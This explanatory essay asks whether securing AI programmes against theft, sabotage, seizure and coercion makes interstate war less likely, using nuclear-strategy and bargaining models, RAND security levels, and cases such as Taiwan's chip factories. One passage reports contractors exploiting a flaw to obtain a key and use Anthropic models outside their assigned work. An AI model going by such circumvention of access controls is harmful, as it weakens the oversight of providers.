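# Does secure control over AI capabilities reduce the risk of war between states, or shift it?

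## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The new program would aim to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what might follow. The government would send AI chips to a compound in the American desert, recruit top researchers, and seek a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Satellites could easily observe the compound, and a rival could attack it before the work was finished.

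Suppose the government tries to fix those weaknesses. It buries the data centres, screens the staff, guards the software against intruders and keeps spare capacity at other sites. It also makes clear that no threat will persuade it to hand over the programme or slow it down. If all of this works, the government has *secure control* over the capability, meaning that it can protect it from theft, sabotage, seizure and coercion by other states. The holder is the state that has or is building the capability, and the rival is the state that fears it or wants it. Does the holder's secure control make war between the two less likely?

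Some strategists would expect secure control to calm the rivalry between states. A rival gains little from a strike that fails, and a state that expects its programme to survive need not treat every alarm as its last chance to act. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) defend a version of this view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to deter conflict by making its whole AI ecosystem more resilient, an approach inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

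Others would expect protection to invite an earlier attack. A rival that expects an AI programme to become superior and impossible to attack may prefer to strike while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that merely pursuing an AI monopoly could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". They propose that states deter such bids by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They estimate that burying a large data centre would add several years to its construction, and a rival could sabotage the site throughout.

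These claims conflict less than they appear to, because the first is mostly about a finished complex and the second about a half-built one. Protection could raise the danger of war while the complex is being built and lower it once the complex is finished.

### What the holder protects, and from what

Theft means copying the capability. The most obvious target is the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough computers. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Sabotage means damaging the capability, with or without explosives. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers who quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected.

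Seizure is physical capture. It matters most for *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status China disputes, so a state could lose access to compute without soldiers coming near its own data centres. Coercion is the use of threats to make the holder surrender or limit the capability. It requires no access to the programme, because a rival can threaten something else the holder values, such as its ports or cities. Hardened buildings and encryption therefore can't deliver secure control by themselves, since they don't stop a government from giving in to such threats.

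AGI has no agreed definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, also requires that the system be able to improve itself and create new applications without human direction, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Most of the strategic alarm depends on that further condition, because AI that builds better AI might turn a small lead into a very large one, whereas AI that only does office work well makes a country richer.

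The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says this may not be technically possible. The state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would be very hard against a nuclear-armed rival. But the paper adds that foreign governments may act out of fear of such an advantage long before anyone knows whether it is possible.

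### Fear and early attack

A state that securely controls AI capabilities may want only its own safety, but its rival cannot be sure of that. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*: the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe, they respond, and all can end up worse off even though none wanted a fight. AI makes this problem worse because it is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A buried data centre, for example, looks much the same in satellite images whether the models inside it design medicines or missiles.

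Fear of this kind can lead to two kinds of attack. A *pre-emptive* attack answers a strike that the attacker believes is imminent. A *preventive* attack comes earlier, when no strike is imminent, because the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now than later. In the early 1960s, before China had tested a bomb, American officials considered a preventive attack to cripple its nuclear programme. Mueller thinks preventive attack is the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, and he counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination among its possible means. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race could tempt states into such attacks. If the holder can show that it is not about to strike, it removes the rival's reason for a pre-emptive attack but not for a preventive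 one.

Governments discourage attacks through *deterrence by denial*, which makes an attack likely to fail, and *deterrence by punishment*, which threatens damaging retaliation. The protection in the desert case is almost all denial: hardening, which makes a target difficult to damage or enter, and resilience, which lets the whole system recover after damage. Mueller points out that the holder pays most of the cost in advance and that the attacker can pick whichever point the holder left exposed. Denial also depends on attacks being expensive. If a cyber intrusion costs almost nothing, a rival has little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. Punishment avoids these problems but needs a believable threat and a known culprit, and covert sabotage may leave the holder unable to identify the attacker.

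### The Cold War case for protection

The claim that secure control reduces the risk of war comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, many politicians and commentators assumed that once both superpowers had thermonuclear weapons, neither would dare to attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argued instead that a force deters an attack only if it can hit back after absorbing one, an ability called *second-strike capability*. Wohlstetter considered a journalist's claim that ten obsolete American bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that even if the Air Force dispersed the bombers to ten sites and put them in extremely strong shelters, a bomber's chance of surviving would be on the order of one in a million.

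If each side can destroy the other's forces by striking first, waiting is the most dangerous thing either can do. The pressure to strike first drops when both sides have forces that can survive an attack. An aggressor can then expect catastrophic damage in return, and a defender has time to check whether an alarm is real. Wohlstetter's example was the US bomber force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a serious but ambiguous warning and turned back unless they received a specific order to continue.

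Wohlstetter didn't think that more weapons always helped. The United States was about to place Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet attack. They could deliver a first strike but were poorly placed to survive one, and he warned that such a force would tend to provoke war. By the same reasoning, a powerful AI programme exposed in the desert is about the worst thing to build, and protecting it looks like an obvious improvement.

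Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether mutual fear of attack can drive two rational players into a war that neither wants. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar in the dark. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

A simple game shows how. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that achieves surprise gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*, with *h* below 1 so that peace is the best outcome for both. Suppose also that each side has some known probability *P* of attacking for no good reason, through accident, madness or a misread signal. A side that holds back gets 1 with probability 1 − *P* and −*h* with probability *P*. A side that attacks gets *h* with probability 1 − *P*, and otherwise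 0. Holding back is therefore the better choice as long as

(1 − *P*) − *Ph* > (1 − *P*)*h*, which simplifies to *P* < 1 − *h*.

Schelling found that the two sides' fears lead to war only past a threshold. Below it, both sides hold back. Once either side's *P* passes it, both attack, one from fear and the other because it can foresee the first side's fear. If *h* is 0.9, a suspicion of one in ten is enough to start the war. If *h* is 0.5, peace survives any suspicion short of one in two. A secure second strike lowers *h* by leaving less to gain from surprise, so the two sides can distrust each other more without going to war. Two years later, *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960) turned this into a programme for arms control, whose aim would be a retaliatory force "less in need of striking quickly to avoid its own destruction".

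### Where the analogy strains

Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence is a matter of comparative risks. An attacker weighs the danger of striking against the danger of not striking, and sometimes the second is greater. He had in mind a Soviet leadership facing a disastrous defeat on its periphery or revolt among its satellites. A protected AI programme could put similar pressure on a rival to strike simply by continuing to run.

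A missile in a silo will be the same next year, so a rival loses nothing by leaving it alone, but an equally protected AI programme keeps working. Its models contribute to the holder's economy and weapons research, and may speed up the development of their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. They note that even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Nobody knows whether a real programme would behave like this. But protection gives the holder time to advance, which a rival in second place has reason to worry about.

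Schelling's game leaves this out, because the payoff of continued peace is always 1. To include it, let *w* be the rival's payoff from peace, so that the rival holds back when *P* < 1 − *h*/*w*. Protected missiles lower *h* and leave *w* roughly unchanged. A protected AI programme also lowers *h*, at least once it is complete, but it may lower *w* too as the holder pulls ahead. If *w* falls below *h*, the rival does better by attacking even when it is certain that the holder has no plan to strike (*P* = 0). That would be a preventive war, and reassurance about surprise attack would not stop it. A promise to share the gains might, if the rival could trust the holder to keep it once the holder was stronger. Theorists call this difficulty the commitment problem.

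Much therefore depends on how far *w* can fall. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it cannot fall very far for a nuclear-armed rival. He doubts that AGI could give any state high confidence in a disarming first strike, because such a strike is enormously complex, nobody can rehearse it in real conditions, and the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys and random movement. A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to conquer or even coerce, however rich and clever the enemy becomes. If Fearon is right, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons already does much to prevent war, and an AI lead threatens a nuclear rival far less than enthusiasts suppose. States without nuclear weapons lack this protection. Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, which may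 have little to do with what it can do.

The analogy is weak in other ways too. Missiles that survive an attack can be used to retaliate, but a state whose data centres survive still has to retaliate with its ordinary military forces. Schelling also thought the most stabilising weapons were those that could hurt the enemy's society but couldn't find and destroy its strategic forces, since they tempted neither side to strike first. That can't be said of an AI programme, because the same models might be used to plan supply routes or to search for submarines.

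Finally, Wohlstetter's protected force made war less likely because the rival's force could also survive an attack. Secure control over a leading AI programme may be designed to keep only one state safe and leave its rival behind. Two states with roughly equal and equally well-protected programmes would be much closer to the Cold War model, though they would still have to worry about who was improving faster.

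The practical order for an analyst judging a plan like the desert complex is to identify the assets and who would want them, then ask whether the rival gains by attacking before the balance shifts and whether the protection gives the rival a deadline for attacking. The next questions are how long the lead would last, since a short lead is hardly worth a war, and whether the contest would simply move to an earlier stage of development. It makes sense to choose a posture only after answering these questions, and then to ask what the holder could credibly promise and what inspectors could confirm.

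## List what is protected, against what, and who would want to take it

A plan like the desert complex has to protect several things, and six matter most to a rival: the model weights, the research ideas behind them, the chips, the data centres that house them, the factories that make the chips, and the staff.

| Asset | Theft | Sabotage | Seizure | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy works as well as the original, which the owner keeps | Corrupted training data or a degraded training run | Adds little to copying if the owner has backups | Demands to share, limit or delete a model |
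| Research ideas | Leaks through code, documents and conversation | Almost impossible once many people know the idea | Only by holding the people who know it | Demands to disclose |
| Chips | Smuggling of small units | Faults hidden in the supply chain | Capture of stock, or takeover by a host state | Cutting off supply |
| Data centres | The building is a way in to the weights | Damage to power, cooling or structure | Invasion, or takeover by a host state | Threats of bombardment, or pressure from a host state |
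| Chip factories | Copying of production know-how | Damage that could take years to repair | Capture moves the output to the rival, if the machines still run | Embargo or blockade |
| Staff | Recruitment as spies | Intimidation or killing | Detention | Threats to relatives |

Theft, sabotage, seizure and embargo differ in what each state has afterwards. If one state steals another's model, both have it. If it wrecks a data centre instead, neither can use that data centre. Seizure transfers the asset, so a state that captured a working chip factory would gain its output and could deny that output to everyone else. An embargo touches neither the weights nor the factory. For example, a navy blockading Taiwan could stop shipments of advanced chips without damaging any factory on the island.

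Stolen weights are valuable because running a model costs little compared with training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might infer it from the weights.

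Research ideas are harder to contain because they aren't stored in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways ideas can leak, and the experts consulted for it rated human spying as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. One of its examples is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. It is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen idea doesn't work immediately, but it can improve every later model the thief builds if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it.

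The risk of chip theft depends partly on size. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that some of Nvidia's data-centre chips are small enough to smuggle, whereas the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A few stolen crates would not change the balance between two large states, but control over supply could, because a state that buys chips it can't make depends on the seller. Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares this dependence to that of an air force flying aircraft its own country cannot design or build. American data centres in turn depend on some components made in China, which IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, treats both as a route for tampering and as a chokepoint that an adversary could exploit.

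Staff are a possible source of leaks in every row of the table, since they have access to most of what the labs protect. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, argue in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that insider threats are a big problem for American labs. They note that many leading researchers at these labs are Chinese nationals, and that the Chinese Communist Party is known to put pressure on people through family and financial ties. If the labs excluded these researchers, they would lose much of their talent, and China might gain some of it.

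Which asset a rival wants depends on what the rival already has. A state with large data centres can use stolen weights at once, while one with few chips can do much less with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, however, that a state with few chips could sell a stolen idea to someone better equipped. A country that hosts foreign data centres may care more about influence over their owner than about the machines. A state at war may only want to disable the asset.

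### How well companies protect weights and ideas

RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system could probably keep out. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, SL2 stops professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 stops crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than a hundred of them a year. SL5 could plausibly stop most of the few top-priority operations run by the most capable states.

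RAND calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights also sit on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. In 2024, RAND said that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible".

Companies rarely disclose where they stand on this scale. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one expert guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The SL5 Task Force is a group trying to make the highest level achievable. According to its page from the Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice does not reach SL5 and, on the default path, probably won't before AI can automate AI research.

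Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more than most about its security. In the safety roadmap it updated in October 2026, it hopes and expects to be highly protected against "most attackers" trying to steal its weights, but it will not promise any particular level of protection against future ones. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much such security would reduce productivity, but had put off matching physical security. It also added goals for the physical security of data centres.

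Anthropic aims to finish its main round of security improvements by July 2027, but thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. Although it expects to have met most of its security goals by then, its programme may become much more valuable to a rival before its defences are finished.

Competition also slows the work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, reports Anthropic's argument that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because Anthropic might otherwise fall behind. The policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if safety requires this of everyone, a company that does less is by its own reasoning doing too little. A government could impose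 the same rules on all its own companies, but they might still fall behind foreign ones.

### What has been stolen so far

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two years earlier, RAND had counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly. These models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and in both cases the weights got out through people who had been given access, not through a break-in. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of good security, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and a company that found one might not disclose it.

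According to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes two cases that the Harris brothers heard about from officials and data-centre operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. In the other, attackers targeted a single component whose failure would have shut a similar site for months. Both data-centre accounts are second-hand, and the companies are unnamed.

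A user can also get much of the benefit of a model without copying it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, though the contractors never held the model's weights.

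A developer can also imitate another company's model by training its own on that model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation produces an imperfect copy, but the imitator needs no spies or access to the data centre, and locking down the weights does not prevent it.

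### Can anyone keep a superpower out?

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, think it implausible that a lab could secure itself against a superpower. They see better security for weights mainly as a way to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Bengio and colleagues partly support this doubt about labs, reporting research that suggests AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. They also expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years.

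The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how well model weights can be protected. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, so a defender can limit how fast data leaves the building and notice when too much does. Staff can work with a model without being able to copy it. RAND defines SL5 as stopping most, rather than all, top-priority operations. Even a defence that occasionally fails forces the attacker to use up scarce tools and risk exposure.

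A government could also threaten to retaliate for theft, even if its security is imperfect. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has not declared how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of AI assets, most of which belong to private companies. Rivals may conclude that an attempt would have few consequences. The paper recommends that the government state consequences such as sanctions, but warns that publicly labelling an asset as strategic tells rivals that it is valuable and perhaps vulnerable.

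The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues seems right about today's labs and about research ideas. It is less convincing about the weights of a single model held by a few people on an isolated network with government help, since nobody has yet built and tested such a system. A holder should probably expect to lose ideas steadily, and can reasonably hope only to keep its best weights from most states most of the time. Theft of either would help a rival catch up, so a protected lead is shorter than it looks.

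### Data centres within range of drones

On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon Web Services cloud data centres in the Gulf in response to Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Iran targeted two sites in the United Arab Emirates, that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and that the damage caused outages across the region. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed structural damage and power loss, and fire suppression systems caused water damage.

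Accounts differ on what damaged the Bahrain site. Iranian state media claimed that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps had deliberately targeted it because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If that is true, Iran treated a commercial cloud facility as a military target. Even if falling debris caused the damage, the claim shows that Iran wanted others to believe it had targeted the site.

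About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among possible military targets in the Gulf, alongside defence contractors. It also threatened a $30 billion data centre in the UAE, part of the Stargate programme of AI sites, but did not strike it.

These attacks show that a much weaker military power can damage large data centres with cheap drones, and that it may be willing to when the owner's government is its enemy. They weren't preventive attacks, since the war had already begun and nothing suggests that Iran wanted to slow anyone's AI research. Iran could not have hoped to capture the buildings or their contents, so it stood to gain only from the damage and the fear of more.

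The strikes also weaken the case for putting the most valuable computing abroad. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build large AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that spies could steal weights or tamper with systems at overseas sites, and that local law might compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. It also warns that if American firms came to depend on foreign sites, host governments could use that dependence in a dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that companies abroad may share a building with tenants they know little about, beyond the reach of American regulators.

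According to Brookings, underground construction, jamming and air defence would help but would be expensive, and they might not protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. A treaty with the host country can settle who may inspect the servers but can't guarantee that a third country won't bomb them.

WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reported that in November 2026 the president threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres overseas. He wants to keep the industry at home for economic reasons, but such a tax would also remove the risks from host governments and some regional wars. A domestic site can still have a known address and a large power line, and enemies with long-range weapons or good hackers could still attack it.

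### When is a prize worth a war?

Theft and sabotage can happen in peacetime, but seizing a data centre or a factory in another country usually means invading it. A state that wants the asset for its own use loses that reason to invade if it expects the asset won't work afterwards.

As early as 1910, the British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest was no longer profitable because modern wealth depended on credit and trade, which war would ruin. The political scientist Peter Liberman examined the historical record in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) and found that conquest often was profitable. Ruthless occupiers, such as Nazi Germany in Western Europe and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, extracted a great deal from industrial societies. Mines and factories kept running because workers had to eat and the occupier could punish those who refused to work.

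Stephen Brooks, another political scientist, argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that conquest had since become less profitable because multinational companies now spread the making of advanced goods over many countries. A conqueror of one country gets only a fragment of the production chain, and the owners of the rest can refuse to supply the conqueror. Brooks made this argument for relations among the most advanced economies and did not expect it to hold everywhere.

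Both can be right, because they describe different kinds of assets. An occupier can force miners to dig coal, and coal burns equally well for anyone. It is much harder to force engineers to solve a problem that only they understand, or to make a foreign company send spare parts. A captured data centre is somewhere in between. Its chips might keep working for a few years if the owner hadn't disabled them, but newer ones would soon outclass them. A thief can copy model weights from another continent, so taking them doesn't require an invasion. The argument matters most for the chip factory, because it is immensely valuable and depends heavily on outsiders.

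### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of Taiwan's advanced chips, and its customers include Nvidia and Apple. If China took Taiwan and kept the factories running, it would control much of the world's supply of the chips that train AI.

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a way to spoil that prize in *Broken Nest*, a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. They argued that the United States could no longer count on defeating an invasion, so it and Taiwan should threaten to make the island costly to own. The central threat was to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. To make this believable, they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the facilities automatically once an invasion was confirmed, along with plans to evacuate the most skilled staff.

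A chip factory might be put out of use without explosives. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the Dutch company ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. These extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest patterns on chips, and only ASML makes them. They also need frequent servicing and spare parts from ASML, so a captured factory would soon struggle even if the machines were not disabled remotely.

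Some Taiwanese officials used that dependence to argue that the threat was unnecessary. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in 2022 that TSMC could not operate without its global suppliers, so China would gain nothing by capturing it. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had made the same point on CNN a few months earlier. This is Brooks's argument applied to a single firm. If they were right, TSMC's dependence on suppliers such as ASML would already deny China most of what *Broken Nest* proposes to deny it through demolition.

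Others objected to the threat itself. In 2023 an American congressman suggested that Washington should warn China it would blow up TSMC. Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, answered that his armed forces would not tolerate it. McKinney and Harris's proposal asks Taiwan to promise to wreck the core of its own economy just when its people would most need it to rebuild. A Chinese leader might well doubt that anyone would go through with this, so McKinney and Harris wanted the mechanism to be automatic. It could then go off by mistake.

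A more basic objection is that China may not want Taiwan for its chips. Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, long before TSMC was founded in 1987. A leadership that sees unification as a national duty might accept the destruction of the factories to achieve it. Disabling the machines would then remove one reason for war but not the main one.

If TSMC's factories destroyed themselves on invasion, that might even serve a second Chinese aim, slowing American AI. When McKinney and Harris wrote, they could assume that losing TSMC would hurt China badly. Since October 2022, American export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, including those TSMC makes, though Washington has at times relaxed the rules. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan and would suffer from losing them, but in advanced AI, the loss of TSMC's factories could now hurt American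 companies more than Chinese ones. If Beijing feared that an American lead in AI was about to become permanent, their destruction would help it prevent that.

Washington and Taipei have not publicly adopted *Broken Nest*. They have moved some chip production to the United States instead. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, and in January 2026 the two governments announced a trade deal under which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States. As the American share of production grows, capturing Taiwan would give China less control over the world's chips, and wrecking the island's factories would do less damage to the United States. The shift may also give Washington less reason to defend Taiwan, which worries many Taiwanese.

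### Taking and stopping

The Taiwan case involves two motives that are easy to confuse. A rival may want to have a capability, or it may want the holder not to have it. Suppose the capability is worth *T* to the rival in its own hands, and that the rival gains *S* when the holder loses it. Let *q* be the chance of capturing it in working order and *C* the expected cost of invading. Assume also that the holder loses the asset whether the invader captures it or wrecks it. Then invasion looks worthwhile when

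*qT* + *S* > *C*.

Remote shut-off switches and loyal suppliers push *q*, the chance that a rival captures the factories intact, towards zero. If *T* is 6, *S* is 1 and *C* is 4, a rival with an 80 per cent chance expects to gain 5.8, which is more than *C*, so it attacks. If *q* is zero, it expects to gain only 1 and does not attack. But if *S* is 5, it attacks even when *q* is zero.

A rival that only wants to stop the holder also has less costly options than invasion. It could cut a data centre's power or hit it with missiles, so the cost it weighs against *S* may be much lower than *C*. The holder of the desert complex could arrange for its weights to erase themselves and its chips to lock if foreign soldiers reached the gate. A rival that wanted the model would then have no reason to invade, but one that feared the model would have as much reason to attack as before, because it wants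 the data centre disabled.

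## Work out whether a rival gains by attacking before the balance shifts

A rival that fears the holder's model gains something by wrecking it. That gain alone does not explain a war, because both sides lose lives and money whoever wins. If two governments can guess roughly how a war would end, they could agree to that result without fighting and keep what the war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that an explanation of war between rational governments has to show why they fail to make that deal.

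His example is two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. A deal is still possible if the odds change. If one of them would win four fights in five, a fight is worth $60 to the stronger and nothing to the weaker, and both prefer any split that gives the stronger between $60 and $100.

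The deal can fail if governments disagree about who would win. If each person in the example is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. They could share what they know, but each has reasons to bluff and keep secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because they didn't think Japan would dare to attack. Japan's army and intelligence service were better than those leaders thought, but explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

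Such disagreements could easily arise over AI. Analysts can count missiles and planes, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government could also enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy's hackers had already compromised its systems.

### A promise that nobody can enforce

The commitment problem can cause a war even when both governments agree on who would win. No court can make the state with the AI capabilities keep a promise of generous terms once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight while the rival's chances are still good.

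A rival can have reason to attack early even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. A state with much better AI could demand ports, markets or freedom to act in a neighbouring country without fighting, and the rival would have to agree or fight a war it would probably lose.

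Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint, nobody could have enforced the promise. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim it was the only cause, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

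Two states could make a deal over a monopoly on AGI even if it seems impossible to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with odds that match their chances in a war, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. The deal could still fail because the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result.

Bargaining is also harder when the thing at stake is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because its leaders expected him to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked. A demand for advanced chips or for access to a model raises the same worry, because a state that gives way will face a stronger opponent at the next negotiation.

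### How large a fall is too large?

Suppose the two states share benefits worth 1 each year, such as territory, trade and influence. The rival would win a war with probability *p* if it attacked this year, and with a lower probability *p′* from next year on. The winner permanently takes all the benefits. Lasting damage from the war reduces what the rival gets by *c* each year, starting with the year of the attack. A benefit next year is worth *d* times the same benefit now, where *d* is less than 1.

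An attack now gives the rival *p* − *c* a year on average, which adds up to

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

Now suppose the rival waits. The most the holder can give it this year is everything, worth 1. From next year the holder is stronger, and it will offer only what the rival could get by fighting then, *p′* − *c* a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*(*p′* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).

The rival attacks if attacking is worth more. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − *d* and collecting terms gives

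*d*(*p* − *p′*) > (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*).

This is Fearon's condition, with the cost of war counted per year instead of as a single sum. The left side is what the rival loses from the shift, and the right side is the most that the holder can concede in advance to make up for it. That amount is limited because the rival can rely only on concessions it receives before the balance changes.

If *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, an attack now is worth 4 to the rival. If the rival's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.45, waiting can be worth as much as 4.15, so the holder can prevent an attack with a large enough offer. If it is about to fall to 0.30, waiting is worth at most 2.8, and the rival attacks even if the holder offers it everything this year. The holder can prevent an attack only if the rival's chance stays above about 0.43.

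The speed of the fall matters as well as its size. Suppose the rival's chances drop from 0.5 to 0.3 in four yearly steps of 0.05. The holder can keep the peace by giving the rival 85 per cent of the benefits in the first year, then 80, 75 and 70 per cent, before the rival's share settles at 20 per cent. These shares are worth a total of 4 to the rival, the same as an attack. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that theorists had treated separately, including surprise attacks.

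The condition assumes that the holder will concede whatever is needed to keep the peace, but few governments would hand over 85 per cent of everything in dispute to a country they were about to overtake. Real states may therefore fight over smaller or slower shifts than the condition requires.

A high enough cost of war removes the danger. If *c* is greater than *p*, the rival does better to give up everything in dispute than to fight, so no fall in *p′* can make it attack. (The inequality overstates the danger in this case because it lets the rival's later share fall below zero, though the holder can't take more than everything.) With *d* and *p* as before, a cost of 0.4 is enough. A holder that can answer an attack with nuclear weapons could easily impose such a cost. The rival may fare poorly in the resulting peace, because it would be too frightened to fight and have little to bargain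 with.

Powell also describes a state that attacks because deterrence has become too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of staying ready indefinitely to hit the Soviet Union harder than it could hit the United States. He feared that this cost might oblige Americans to consider starting a war at the best available moment. He never started one, but a rival that had to spend more each year to keep up with the holder's AI might reason the same way.

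### When the shift is uncertain or hidden

Now suppose the rival is unsure, and sees a probability *u* that its chances will fall to 0.30 and otherwise expects no change. The left side of the condition becomes *du*(*p* − *p′*), which is 0.18*u* in the example, and the rival gains by attacking once *u* exceeds one in three. If the possible fall is to 0.10, the threshold is one in six. The rival can therefore gain by attacking without being convinced that AGI is near or that it will be decisive. Patell and Guest suggest that measures to reassure rivals could work by keeping their fear below the level at which they would attack, which is easier if they were never certain.

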